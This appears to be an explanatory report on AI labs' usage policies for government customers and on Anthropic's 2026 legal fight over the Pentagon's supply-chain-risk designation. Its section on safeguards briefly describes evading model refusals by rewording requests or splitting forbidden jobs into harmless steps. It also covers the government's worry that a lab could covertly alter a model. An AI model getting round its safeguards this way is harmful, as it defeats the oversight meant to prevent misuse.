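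Anthropic gave the Pentagon more permissive terms than its public pages suggest. The Pentagon's version of the policy allowed offensive cyber operations. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic later agreed to drop most of the remaining restrictions, except the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

OpenAI's policy requires customers to get the company's approval before they use its models for national security, intelligence or law enforcement. OpenAI decides case by case, under principles that it says also cover its existing work with the Pentagon. The principles rule out mass domestic surveillance, which OpenAI defines to include "unauthorized or unconstrained collection, analysis, or monitoring". An agency could argue that a search of millions of Americans' records falls outside this definition because its lawyers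 authorized the search and its internal rules constrained it.

OpenAI's principles also rule out using its models to retaliate against people for lawfully exercising their rights, or to get around elections and oversight. These bans fit presidential misuse better than a general ban on surveillance does, because they concern the purpose of the work as well as its scale. They are also harder to apply, since an agency that wanted to use the models to punish protesters would probably give OpenAI another reason for using them.

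OpenAI requires "appropriate human judgment" over the use of force but doesn't require a person to approve every strike. People may instead decide in advance what type of target a system may attack, where, and for how long. A drone that chose its own targets within those limits might therefore be allowed.

Google allows exceptions where "substantial benefits to the public" outweigh the harms, which could cover government work but doesn't mention it. xAI's policy has no exception for governments, but it contains few rules that a government would need an exemption from.

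### What makes a rule effective

A contract term restrains a customer who respects it or who fears a lawsuit or the loss of the service, but by itself it cannot stop a customer from breaking it in secret.

A lab can also train the model to refuse forbidden requests. This training is part of the model's weights, so it applies wherever the model runs, including on networks the lab can't see. But the model has only the information users give it, so it may not recognize a forbidden job that an agency has split into harmless-looking steps. Users can also reword a request until the model accepts it, and the lab can train a more permissive version for a government customer.

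Live filters are separate programs that check prompts and answers and can block some of them. A lab can change a filter without retraining the model, which helps when users find a new way around a rule. But filters that judge each request in isolation share the model's weakness.

Monitoring can catch what a filter misses, because staff and software can look for patterns across many requests. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, a help page on how the company applies its rules, describes a combination of automated systems and human review. Anthropic's Safeguards Team looks for violations and can warn customers or slow, suspend, or end their access. Cutting off access is the most powerful of these measures, and it stops even a customer who has found a way past the model's training and the filters.

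When the government runs its own copy of the model, the contract and the model's training still apply. A filter remains only if the government agrees to run it, and the one on Claude Gov can't block anything. The lab loses its monitoring and its power to cut off access, which it most needs when a customer acts in bad faith.

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* criticizes other labs for relying mainly on usage policies in national security work. OpenAI was defending its own new contract at the time, but the criticism is fair, if incomplete. OpenAI's principles call for combining several kinds of safeguards and suggest that high-risk projects may need audit logs and programs that detect misuse. They also say that the company may have limited visibility into highly sensitive work, and call for government oversight officials to monitor how agencies use the models. Records of that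 use could expose misuse that no lab employee would see. But if the officials answer to the president, he may be able to remove them.

### What the court found about Claude Gov

In August 2026 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that Anthropic's limits on the Pentagon's use of Claude were "purely contractual", and that the company could not enforce them by technical means or directly see how the Pentagon was using the model.

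The finding helped Anthropic in court, because a company that can't reach an installed model can't sabotage it. But it also weakens the argument that companies can restrain a president, because two of the six conditions, knowledge and the ability to withhold, mostly aren't met for this kind of installation.

Anthropic could still have learned of a misuse from a whistleblower, a reporter or another contractor. One of its executives once questioned Claude's use in a military operation while talking to a company that supplied software to the Pentagon. Emil Michael then cited the conversation as a reason to consider Anthropic a risk, even though Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use. A lab may therefore be penalized for asking about secret work, whatever answer it gets.

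This lack of knowledge also limits what a lab can say after something goes wrong. In a Bloomberg interview in June 2026, Amodei said Anthropic did not know whether the military had used Claude in connection with a strike on a school in Minab, Iran. He added that such a use would not have crossed the company's red lines, which shows how narrow its remaining restrictions were.

If Anthropic had learned of a forbidden use, it would have had few ways to stop it. The Pentagon's platform partners had agreed to the usage policy, so Anthropic might have had to complain through one of them. Suing the federal government for breach of contract usually leads to money damages rather than an order to stop.

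The lab's main leverage would have been its next model, because the Pentagon wants new models quickly. The AI strategy that the Department of War (2026) adopted on January 9 says the military can't work with models that are "months or years old" and tells officials to seek new ones within 30 days of their public release. Being able to withhold new models gives a lab some power over a long surveillance program, but not over a quick search.

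A lab might try to negotiate a live view of government use or a remote shutoff, but the president has since told national security agencies not to accept a shutoff. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, requires these agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system their missions depend on, prevent its use, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law permits, agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. Agencies may grant exceptions of up to a year.

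There is a good reason for this rule, since soldiers could die if a supplier switched off a system during a battle or an enemy seized the supplier's controls. But the rule would apply equally to an unlawful mission. It leaves a lab with its contract, any refusals it has trained into the model, and the choice of whether to supply another model.

### The "all lawful uses" term

In the January strategy, Hegseth also made the "all lawful uses" term general Pentagon policy. He wrote that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He gave officials 180 days, until July 8, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* interprets the president's June memorandum as a further attempt to keep suppliers from setting limits.

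A lab that accepts the term without adding its own limits can object under the contract only to illegal uses. But the term itself does not require the lab to remove refusals trained into the model, although the Pentagon could choose a supplier whose model refused less.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for many federal agencies, proposed something similar for civilian contracts in March 2026. The draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have required contracting officers to add a new clause to AI contracts. Mondaq's *GSA's New AI Clause* explains that the clause would have given the government an irrevocable license to use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose". The clause would also have overridden any conflicting terms of service from the supplier.

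The draft went further than the Pentagon's strategy in one respect, by prohibiting systems from refusing to produce data or conduct analyses because of the supplier's "discretionary policies". A lab that had trained its model not to profile citizens by their political views could have broken its contract whenever the model declined to do so. The draft would thus have restricted trained refusals, one of the few safeguards that remain when the government runs its own copy of a model.

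After companies commented, GSA pulled back from the sweeping license in a new draft in June, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). GSA issued the clause on September 28. It took effect on October 19 and covers matters such as data protection, intellectual property, notice of model changes, and responsibility for subcontractors, according to Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026). *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that GSA has yet to go through formal rulemaking, so the terms for civilian agencies may change again.

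### When a use counts as lawful

Bulk purchases of location data show how much the term can allow. *Chatrie* did not settle whether agencies need a warrant for records they buy, so the Pentagon could treat analysis of purchased records as a lawful use until a court or Congress decides otherwise. A lab that had accepted the term would need to persuade someone that the purchase itself was illegal.

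A similar problem arises when an agency already holds the records. Surveillance law deals much more with how the government collects information than with what an agency may infer from information it lawfully has. An agency with visa files, travel records and public social media posts could use a model to infer who is likely to join an antigovernment protest. It may not need a new warrant, even though the result reveals far more than any of the files did.

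The Privacy Act restricts how agencies share and match certain records, and the First Amendment forbids them from punishing people for protected speech. Some judges have suggested that combining many details of a person's life can amount to a search, even if collecting each detail does not. A lab could raise these arguments, but it would be relying on unsettled law, often without knowing which records the agency had combined.

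The hardest case is a secret legal opinion. Justice Department lawyers can advise the president that a program is lawful without publishing their reasoning, and agencies normally rely on that advice. Judges sometimes issue secret rulings too. In 2006 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approved the bulk collection of Americans' phone records under a law that allowed the government to obtain records "relevant" to an investigation. The public learned of this in 2013 from Snowden's leaks, and in 2015 a federal appeals court held that Congress had never authorized the program.

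For those years, an "all lawful uses" term would in practice have covered AI analysis of the phone records. A lab that suspected the collection was unlawful could not have read the opinion it needed to challenge, and officials could truthfully have told the lab that a court had approved it. The term gives a lab little protection if the customer's own lawyers decide what is lawful and the lab can't see their reasons.

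The Pentagon writes some of the rules on autonomous weapons itself. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use*, a blog post written with advice from an expert in national security law, points out that Congress has regulated the use of force in general but has left autonomous weapons mainly to a Pentagon directive. The directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment", which the post describes as too vague to constrain much. The president's June memorandum ordered Hegseth to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. A lab that accepted "all lawful uses" in January might therefore end up supporting a use in December that the old directive would have ruled out.

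The June memorandum forbids national security agencies to use AI to censor free speech or to conduct "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance". That would help if officials were breaking an established rule, but it adds little in the cases above, where the dispute is about whether the practice is unlawful at all. The memorandum also states that it creates no rights anyone can enforce in court against the government, so neither a lab nor a person under surveillance could sue under it.

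### The government's case for leaving limits to the law

The administration's main argument is that the government should decide how the military uses AI, because voters choose the president and Congress, and courts can review what officials do, while nobody elected the executives of an AI company. Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* also quotes him as saying that the department will use AI "within the laws governing the activities of the department", so he is not arguing for AI without rules.

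If several labs supplied parts of the same system, a commander might also have to follow several sets of private rules, some written mainly for businesses and consumers. Michael said that in a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic's leaders expected the Pentagon to call the company in real time when it needed an exception. No military could plan around having to call a supplier in the middle of a battle. However, the court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought control over operations beyond its usage policy.

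Even the labs accept part of this case. Amodei said that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. OpenAI's principles say that accountable democratic institutions should decide how governments use AI, rather than "a small group of private actors".

The argument is most persuasive for ordinary military operations, where Congress funds the work, commanders answer for the results, and delay can cost lives. It is weaker for surveillance of Americans. People who don't know that an agency is watching them can't challenge it in court, and a member of Congress can't easily fix a legal interpretation that the administration has kept secret. In those cases, a company that relies on the law may in effect be relying on how the administration's lawyers interpret it.

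### Limits that Congress could write

A statute would answer the administration's objection to private rules, because elected legislators would have passed it. It would also bind an agency no matter which lab supplied the model. If Congress banned a practice, the ban would automatically narrow every "all lawful uses" contract, and a lab could refuse to help without defending its own values.

In April 2024 the House voted 219 to 199 for a bill that would have stopped police and intelligence agencies from buying records they would otherwise need a court order to get, but the Senate never voted on it.

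Members of both parties sought a warrant rule for Section 702 in 2026, and the matter was still unsettled in mid-November. The rule would restrict only one kind of search through records the government already holds. It would not stop an agency from using AI to combine purchased location data with public posts, or affect autonomous weapons. Even under a broader law, a lab could not see inside a classified network, so judges, inspectors or members of Congress would still have to find out whether the agency was obeying the law.

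## Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms, 2025 to 2026

In late 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept the "all lawful uses" term, and in February 2026 the company refused. They disagreed about what a contract should allow. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California mentioned no particular surveillance program or weapon that the Pentagon wanted Claude for when it set out the undisputed facts. The dispute is therefore good evidence of how an administration may treat a lab that refuses its terms, but weaker evidence of whether refusal can stop misuse.

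### A valued supplier

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office made the July 2025 agreement, worth up to $200 million over two years, to get help using AI across the department. The month before, the government had cleared Claude for its most sensitive unclassified work. Pentagon officials called Claude "far and away the best" model, according to Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in one of its two lawsuits. In August Anthropic agreed to offer Claude to all three branches of government for a nominal $1, as Judson, Wingrove and Eastland reported for Bloomberg in *Trump directs US government agencies to stop using Anthropic products*.

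Other parts of the administration were already unhappy with the company. Albergotti (2025), in *Anthropic irks White House with limits on models' use*, cited two senior officials who said Anthropic had turned down requests from federal law enforcement contractors to use Claude for tasks that included surveillance of US citizens. The officials suspected Anthropic of enforcing its rules selectively for political reasons and complained that the rules were vague. Albergotti noted that the usage policy did not define "domestic surveillance". In some cases contractors had no good alternative, because Claude was the only leading model cleared for top secret work.

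### The two red lines

The Pentagon made its demand in autumn 2025, when it and Anthropic began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. It wanted the "all lawful uses" term to also cover its contractors and their subcontractors.

Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, which people on both sides came to call red lines. The Pentagon could not use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. Neither ban was new, and Anthropic says it knew of no Pentagon objection to them when the department began using Claude Gov.

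Anthropic was willing to help the military fight. Its terms already allowed intelligence work and offensive cyber operations. Claude also ran inside Maven Smart System, Palantir's software platform for military intelligence analysis and weapons targeting, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon informed Anthropic it is a supply chain risk, official says*. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* relays an Al Jazeera report that US forces used Claude in the January 2026 operation that captured Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei said Anthropic had never objected to a particular military operation.

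Amodei and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, argued over the two restrictions by email from December 4, 2025, to March 4, 2026. Michael asked Anthropic to trust the Pentagon and its "principle of all lawful use cases". On January 15 Amodei explained his proposed limits in detail, writing that they were based on Anthropic's knowledge of how its models behave and fail, and that the company was not second-guessing how the Pentagon ran its operations. He offered more than once to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it preferred one. The district court described the private negotiations as consistently respectful.

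### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough to control lethal weapons without a person involved, and that a mistake could kill American troops or civilians. Anthropic was well placed to give this warning because it had trained and tested the model. But the Pentagon also tests each version of Claude before using it, and could reply that the military should decide how much risk to accept. The argument would also no longer apply if a later model proved reliable enough.

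Amodei wrote that AI "fundamentally changes what is possible" in surveillance, in ways that existing law did not anticipate. Anthropic also worried about reliability, because Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended.

Better models would make the legal problem worse, so this objection should last longer than the one about weapons. It is also easier to challenge on democratic grounds, because Anthropic was refusing to support something it accepted might be legal. The Pentagon could say that Congress should decide whether to change the law.

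The company also gave a reason that did not depend on the technology, saying that removing the two limits would "erode the very purpose" for which its founders had created it.

### The Pentagon's reasons

The Pentagon feared that a supplier could limit a lawful operation, which could happen even if everyone at Anthropic acted in good faith. Suppose a contractor builds Claude into a system that helps defend a base against drones. If the boundary of "lethal autonomous warfare" is unclear, officers may not know whether they can use the system at its fastest setting, and they can't wait for lawyers to settle the question during an attack. Michael wrote in a March 2 memo that Anthropic's terms amounted to an "operational veto".

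He also warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior during an operation if it thought the Pentagon had crossed a red line. The government later dropped this claim but kept a narrower one, that Anthropic trains every model and could secretly build its own moral and policy judgments into the next one. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that a federal appeals court in Washington accepted a version of the narrower claim in September.

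Any lab could alter a model before delivering it, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI models whose workings are hard to inspect. The government singled out Anthropic because it no longer trusted the company, partly due to Anthropic's public criticism. A company that opposes some lawful uses does have a motive to obstruct them that a more compliant supplier lacks. But Anthropic reasonably answered that a real saboteur would have accepted the Pentagon's terms without complaint and interfered in secret.

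The fear that Anthropic could veto an operation is more persuasive because it does not assume sabotage, and it gives the Pentagon a sound reason to buy from another supplier. Amodei told the department he knew of no operation that the restrictions had obstructed, but the Pentagon could reasonably want to avoid a first case.

### The ultimatum

By early 2026 both sides were making their case in public. Amodei published his essay on AI and autocracy in January and discussed the subject with The New York Times on February 12. According to news reports, Hegseth said the Pentagon would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

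Hegseth met Amodei and other Anthropic representatives on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on Friday, February 27, to accept "all lawful uses". Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, gave this account of the meeting, and the government did not dispute it.

Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, the Pentagon would designate it a supply chain risk. This formal finding that a supplier endangers government systems lets an agency exclude the supplier and bar contractors from using it in covered work. He said he would also stop Anthropic from working with the Pentagon's partners or any other agency. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to make the company supply Claude without its restrictions.

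The two threats seem to conflict, because the first implied that Claude was too dangerous for the military to use and the second implied that it was too important to do without. Hegseth could have reconciled them by arguing that it is dangerous to depend on a supplier you don't trust. But he did not suggest at the meeting that Claude was unsafe or insecure, so both threats look more like ways of forcing Anthropic to sign.

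Amodei answered publicly on February 26. He wrote that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" accept the demand, but acknowledged that the Pentagon was entitled to choose contractors that shared its vision.

At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, Trump posted on Truth Social that every federal agency must immediately stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help with the transition. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced on X that he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. Anthropic replied that day that "no amount of intimidation or punishment" would change its position and that it would challenge any designation in court.

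### What the administration imposed

The administration took four separate measures, which news reports often merged into one "blacklisting".

| Measure | Date | What it barred |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's post | February 27 | All use of Anthropic's technology by federal agencies, after a phase-out of up to six months for some |
| Hegseth's post | February 27 | "Any commercial activity" with Anthropic by companies that do business with the military |
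| Designation under 10 U.S.C. 3252 | March 3 | Anthropic's products and services in purchases for national security systems, whether it sold them directly or as a subcontractor |
| Designation under 41 U.S.C. 4713 | March 3 | Anthropic's work on Pentagon contracts, and contractors' use of its products in that work |

Hegseth's post would have affected the most private companies. Taken literally, it would have barred a company that sold boots to the army from using Claude in its accounting department. The government later conceded that no statute authorized this ban.

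Section 3252 comes from a 2010 law meant to protect the Pentagon's most sensitive information systems, such as those used for intelligence, military command and weapons. Section 4713 is part of a 2018 law that Congress passed after concerns about Kaspersky, a Russian software company, and the Chinese telecommunications firms Huawei and ZTE. Agencies other than the Pentagon can also use Section 4713, and a designation under it could lead an interagency council to exclude a company from the rest of the government.

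Both statutes define a supply chain risk as a risk of sabotage or similar interference, and they require the secretary to find that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. Anthropic said it knew of no earlier designation under section 4713.

The formal designations were much narrower than the two posts. Amodei said on March 5 that customers could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon. Microsoft's lawyers reached a similar conclusion, and the company kept offering Claude to customers other than the department. But Hegseth had not withdrawn his post, so a cautious contractor still had reason to worry.

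Civilian agencies acted quickly. The General Services Administration suspended Anthropic's models on its AI platform the same day, and the government's personnel office blocked access to Claude. State Department staff received an internal message "to cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP". The following week, DHS leaders ordered firewall blocks on Anthropic's tools.

### The talks after the ban

Michael and Amodei kept negotiating. On the morning of March 4, Michael wrote that he had reviewed Anthropic's latest draft with the Pentagon's lawyers and thought the two sides were "very close here". He apparently attached new contract language. Later that day Anthropic received the two designations, which Hegseth had signed on March 3.

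This is strong evidence against the official explanation, because an agency would be unlikely to rush into a new contract with a company it believed might sabotage its weapons. The evidence fits better with an attempt to get a deal on the Pentagon's terms, or to punish Anthropic publicly while settling with it in private.

Also on March 4, the news site The Information published a memo that Amodei had sent to employees on February 27. In it he wrote that Pentagon officials disliked Anthropic partly because it had not given Trump "dictator-style praise". Amodei apologized the next day and said the two sides had recently discussed how Anthropic might still work with the military. That evening Michael posted that no negotiation was active, according to The Telegraph India's *Pentagon labels Anthropic a 'supply-chain risk', CEO vows to challenge designation*. The leak may have ended the chance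 of a deal, but it can't have caused the designations, because Hegseth had already signed them.

### Seven months to remove Claude

In early March the Pentagon's chief information officer told the department to remove Anthropic's products from all its systems within 180 days. The United States had attacked Iran the day after Hegseth's announcement, and the military was using Claude in the campaign. A judge in California temporarily blocked the orders in late March, but left the Pentagon free to change suppliers. The section 4713 designation, which Anthropic had challenged in a different court, stayed in force.

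On September 3, a week after the California judge ruled for Anthropic, Michael posted that the company was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk" for the Pentagon and defense contractors (Washington Examiner, *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a 'supply chain risk' despite court ruling*). Curi (2026), in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*, took his post and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's remarks as signs that the administration was not fully united on Anthropic. A week later, the Pentagon had moved 90 percent of its classified AI work away from the company, according to Constantin (2026), in *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*.

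On October 5, more than seven months after Hegseth set his six-month limit, the Pentagon told the BBC that it "has ceased the use of Anthropic products". It gave MeriTalk the same statement (*DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI After Court Upholds Supply Chain Risk*). *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, MyJoyOnline's republication of the BBC report, cites people familiar with the matter who said the department was still using Claude the week before, including in operations against Iran. Lauren Kahn, a former defense official now at Georgetown University, said the delay showed that such tools are "not just plug and play". Claude was especially hard to remove because Maven relied on it heavily.

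The slow replacement of Anthropic's model gave the company very little power over the president, because the Pentagon kept using the model while it arranged for new ones. Anthropic could not switch off the installed copies and had offered to help with the handover. The Pentagon bore the trouble and expense of changing suppliers but never had to fight without the model.

### Mythos and the latest statements

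While the Pentagon was removing Claude, other officials wanted Anthropic's newest model, Mythos. On April 17, ten days after the company announced the model, Amodei met senior White House officials to discuss working together on it. News reports at the time said NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun deploying Mythos, and that the White House budget office was preparing rules to let other agencies use it. One of the BBC's sources said Pentagon employees used Anthropic's tools, including Mythos models, throughout the dispute.

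When asked about this on CNBC in May, Michael called Mythos "a separate national security moment" because it could find and fix security flaws, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The administration was therefore willing to make an exception for an unusually useful model, even from a company it had called a threat. Anthropic shared Mythos with government partners, so nobody learned how much pressure it could have applied by withholding the model.

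After the appeals court in Washington upheld the section 4713 designation on September 25, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The administration opposed the request on November 18, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026).

Two days later, Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply chain risk. Asked whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all, he said it was not using it for "war activities", for its supply chain or for the things Anthropic refused to do. His answer was less absolute than the October statement and left open whether the department still used Anthropic's models for other work, such as cybersecurity.

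Michael also complained that Anthropic's terms barred "battlefield management applications" and weapons development. Those bans would rule out much more military work than the two restrictions in the court record. The military had also used Claude for months inside Maven, which Bloomberg describes as a battle management system. Michael may have been describing Anthropic's standard policy, which does ban designing weapons, rather than the terms it had offered the Pentagon. The difference matters to defense contractors, because many of them develop weapons and would have little use for a model they couldn't use for that.

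## What the courts decided about punishing Anthropic

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9, 2026, five days after it received the supply chain risk designations. In August a judge in San Francisco held that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism, but in September an appeals court in Washington held that the Pentagon could exclude Anthropic from defense work. The rulings differ mainly because the courts applied different statutes, though the courts also disagreed about retaliation.

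### Two statutes and two courts

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two laws, and challenges to the two designations go to different courts. A challenge under 41 U.S.C. 4713 must go straight to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit. The other law, 10 U.S.C. 3252, specifies no special court, so Anthropic challenged that designation before a federal trial judge in San Francisco, where it is based. The same suit covered Trump's and Hegseth's social media posts of February 27.

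Section 4713 normally requires an agency to give a company 30 days' notice and a chance to respond, while Section 3252 requires neither, according to Lawfare. But the agency can delay the notice if it finds an urgent national security need, and the Pentagon made both designations effective immediately. Anthropic (2026) told the Washington court that it did not receive the formal determination until March 19, ten days after it sued.

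The two laws also define a supply chain risk differently.

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 (San Francisco) | 41 U.S.C. 4713 (Washington) |
|---|---|---|
| Who poses the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
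| To what end | To surveil, deny, disrupt or "otherwise degrade" the system | To surveil, deny, disrupt or "otherwise manipulate" the product |
| What the law protects | National security systems | Information technology that agencies buy, more broadly |

Section 4713 is wider because the supplier doesn't have to be an adversary. "Manipulate" is also more neutral than "subvert", since a company can manipulate a product's design without meaning harm. But each word ends a list that begins with sabotage, which suggests that Congress mainly had hostile acts in mind.

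### How courts test for retaliation

To prove retaliation in the San Francisco case, Anthropic had to show that the First Amendment protected its speech, that the government's response would discourage a person of ordinary firmness from speaking again, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government could still win by proving that it would have done the same thing without the speech, but proving that it could lawfully have done so would not be enough.

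Courts give the government more freedom to penalize speech when it acts as an employer or a customer. In *Pickering v. Board of Education* (1968), a school board had fired a teacher for criticizing it in a letter to a newspaper. The Supreme Court weighed his right to speak against the board's interest in running its schools well. In 1996 the Court extended this balancing test to government contractors. An agency may therefore be able to end a contract over speech that seriously disrupts its work, though it could not fine a private citizen for saying the same thing.

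### Judge Lin's finding of retaliation

On March 26, 17 days after Anthropic sued, Judge Rita Lin issued a preliminary injunction, which stopped the administration from carrying out the two posts and the Section 3252 designation while the case continued. On August 27, she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims in a 59-page decision. She ruled without a trial because she found no real dispute about the facts that mattered.

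The government argued that the case involved contract terms and no protected speech. Lin disagreed, because the Supreme Court has held that contract negotiations can raise matters of great public concern. Anthropic was debating how far the government should be able to use frontier AI, which affects many more people than the two parties to the contract.

The government did not dispute that its measures would discourage an ordinary company from speaking. More than 100 business customers had contacted Anthropic, worried about what might happen if they kept working with it. One partner with a contract worth several million dollars a year switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the measures would cost it billions of dollars in 2026 if they took full effect.

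Lin relied largely on what officials had written to establish the motive. In his post, Hegseth accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling". The only analysis behind the designation was in a four-page memo of March 2, in which Emil Michael concluded that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in "an increasingly hostile manner through the press".

The timing supported the same conclusion. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the record did not mention a supply chain risk until after the dispute became public. Trump and Hegseth announced the punishment the day after Amodei published his refusal, before the Pentagon had begun the formal process. Lin thought this made little sense except as an attempt to make a public example of the company.

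The government's best reply was that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused privately. Amodei had written about AI safety for years, but the administration punished the company only after it rejected the Pentagon's terms.

The first of Lin's two answers was that Anthropic's restrictions had been in place for two years, during which the Pentagon had praised Claude and granted the company a top secret clearance. This is suggestive but not conclusive, because a customer's needs can change, and the Pentagon had begun asking for new terms in autumn 2025.

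Her other answer is harder to rebut. By the summer, the government was arguing that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model regardless of what the contract allowed. If that was the government's real concern, accepting the Pentagon's terms would not have addressed it. But Hegseth had told Anthropic in February that it could avoid the designation by accepting those terms.

Lin held that the more lenient *Pickering* approach did not apply, because the administration had forbidden other companies to trade with Anthropic, which goes far beyond a dissatisfied customer's power to stop buying. She said Anthropic would win even under *Pickering*, since the measures affected agencies with no role in national security and private business with no connection to the military.

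At the hearing, she asked the government's lawyer whether it would be unconstitutional to end a contract solely to stop criticism of the president. The lawyer would not answer yes or no. The Supreme Court's cases on contractors leave little doubt that it would be unconstitutional, but the lawyer's response suggests that the administration wanted to keep that option open.

### The other grounds for Lin's ruling

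Lin also found that the administration had denied Anthropic due process, the Fifth Amendment right to notice and a chance to object before the government takes away something the law protects. Damage to a company's reputation isn't enough by itself to trigger this right, but it is when the government also takes away a legal right, such as the right to compete for government contracts on the same terms as everyone else. On August 18 the D.C. Circuit had applied this rule to Hesai, a Chinese laser-sensor maker that the Pentagon had listed as a "Chinese military company".

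Giving Anthropic notice could have changed the outcome. Michael assumed in his memo that the company might be able to disable Claude during a military operation, and Anthropic could have explained that it has no access to installed copies. The Pentagon showed no emergency that prevented it from asking. It couldn't cite secrecy either, because it later filed the whole record publicly in court.

Lin held that Section 3252 covers covert attacks and that a supplier does not become a saboteur by openly insisting on contract terms. She reasoned that many suppliers could secretly tamper with their software, so if distrusting a supplier were enough, the secretary could apply the label to any supplier he found difficult.

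The Pentagon had also skipped required steps. The law required it to tell Congress which less intrusive measures it had considered, but Hegseth's six identical letters to congressional committees discussed none. Pentagon rules required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael supplied one instead, while he was still negotiating with Anthropic.

Finally, Lin found the designation "arbitrary and capricious". Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a court can set aside a decision on that ground if the agency has not reasonably explained it. Michael dated his memo one business day after Hegseth announced the result. On March 17 he told the court that Anthropic might shut off Claude during an operation, but in another declaration a week later he discussed only the danger of future models. Lin also cited Michael's March 4 email saying that a deal was "very close",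 and concluded that the official reason was probably a pretext.

In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) criticizes the decision on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with Trump. He accepts that courts can review national security decisions and that a company may criticize the government. But he thinks Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty commanders face when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. That uncertainty is a good reason for the Pentagon to find another supplier, but it doesn't explain why Hegseth tried to stop every military contractor from doing business with Anthropic.

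### What Lin ordered

Lin held that Anthropic was entitled to have the Section 3252 designation and Hegseth's ban set aside. She also granted a permanent injunction to keep agencies from resuming Trump's order or retaliating again, and left the injunction's exact terms to a separate order. She refused the government's request to suspend the injunction for seven days.

Lin held that Anthropic had not shown one of its broader claims, that Trump had no power to issue his order at all. Her decision therefore depends on why and how the administration acted, and does not establish that a president lacks the power to tell agencies to stop using a product.

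The judge also did not require the Pentagon to buy anything from Anthropic. She wrote that it was "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice". Her ruling does not prevent agencies from lawfully ending their contracts, so a company in Anthropic's position can lose the government's business even if it wins on nearly every point in court.

### The refusal of a stay in Washington

In the Washington case, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit for a stay, which would have suspended the Section 4713 designation until the court ruled. Three judges refused on April 8. According to MeriTalk, they weighed what they called "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in how the Pentagon obtained AI during a war. Anthropic had estimated that it could lose hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars.

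The judges agreed to decide the case quickly and heard arguments on May 19, but they did not rule until September 25, more than six months after Anthropic sued. The designation stayed in force throughout. By June 4, three months after the exclusion began, the company had also received the Pentagon's answer on whether it would reconsider the designation, according to the docket in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

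Anthropic had far more outside support than the government did. The docket lists briefs supporting Anthropic from 149 former judges, former heads of the military services, technology trade associations, Rozenshtein, and employees of OpenAI and Google writing in a personal capacity. The only outside brief listed for the government came from Thayer.

### Judge Katsas's reading of "manipulate"

The court ruled two to one for the Pentagon. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, which Judge Neomi Rao joined. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that both judges had asked about AI's unpredictability at the May argument, and that Rao had called Claude "a fundamental black box".

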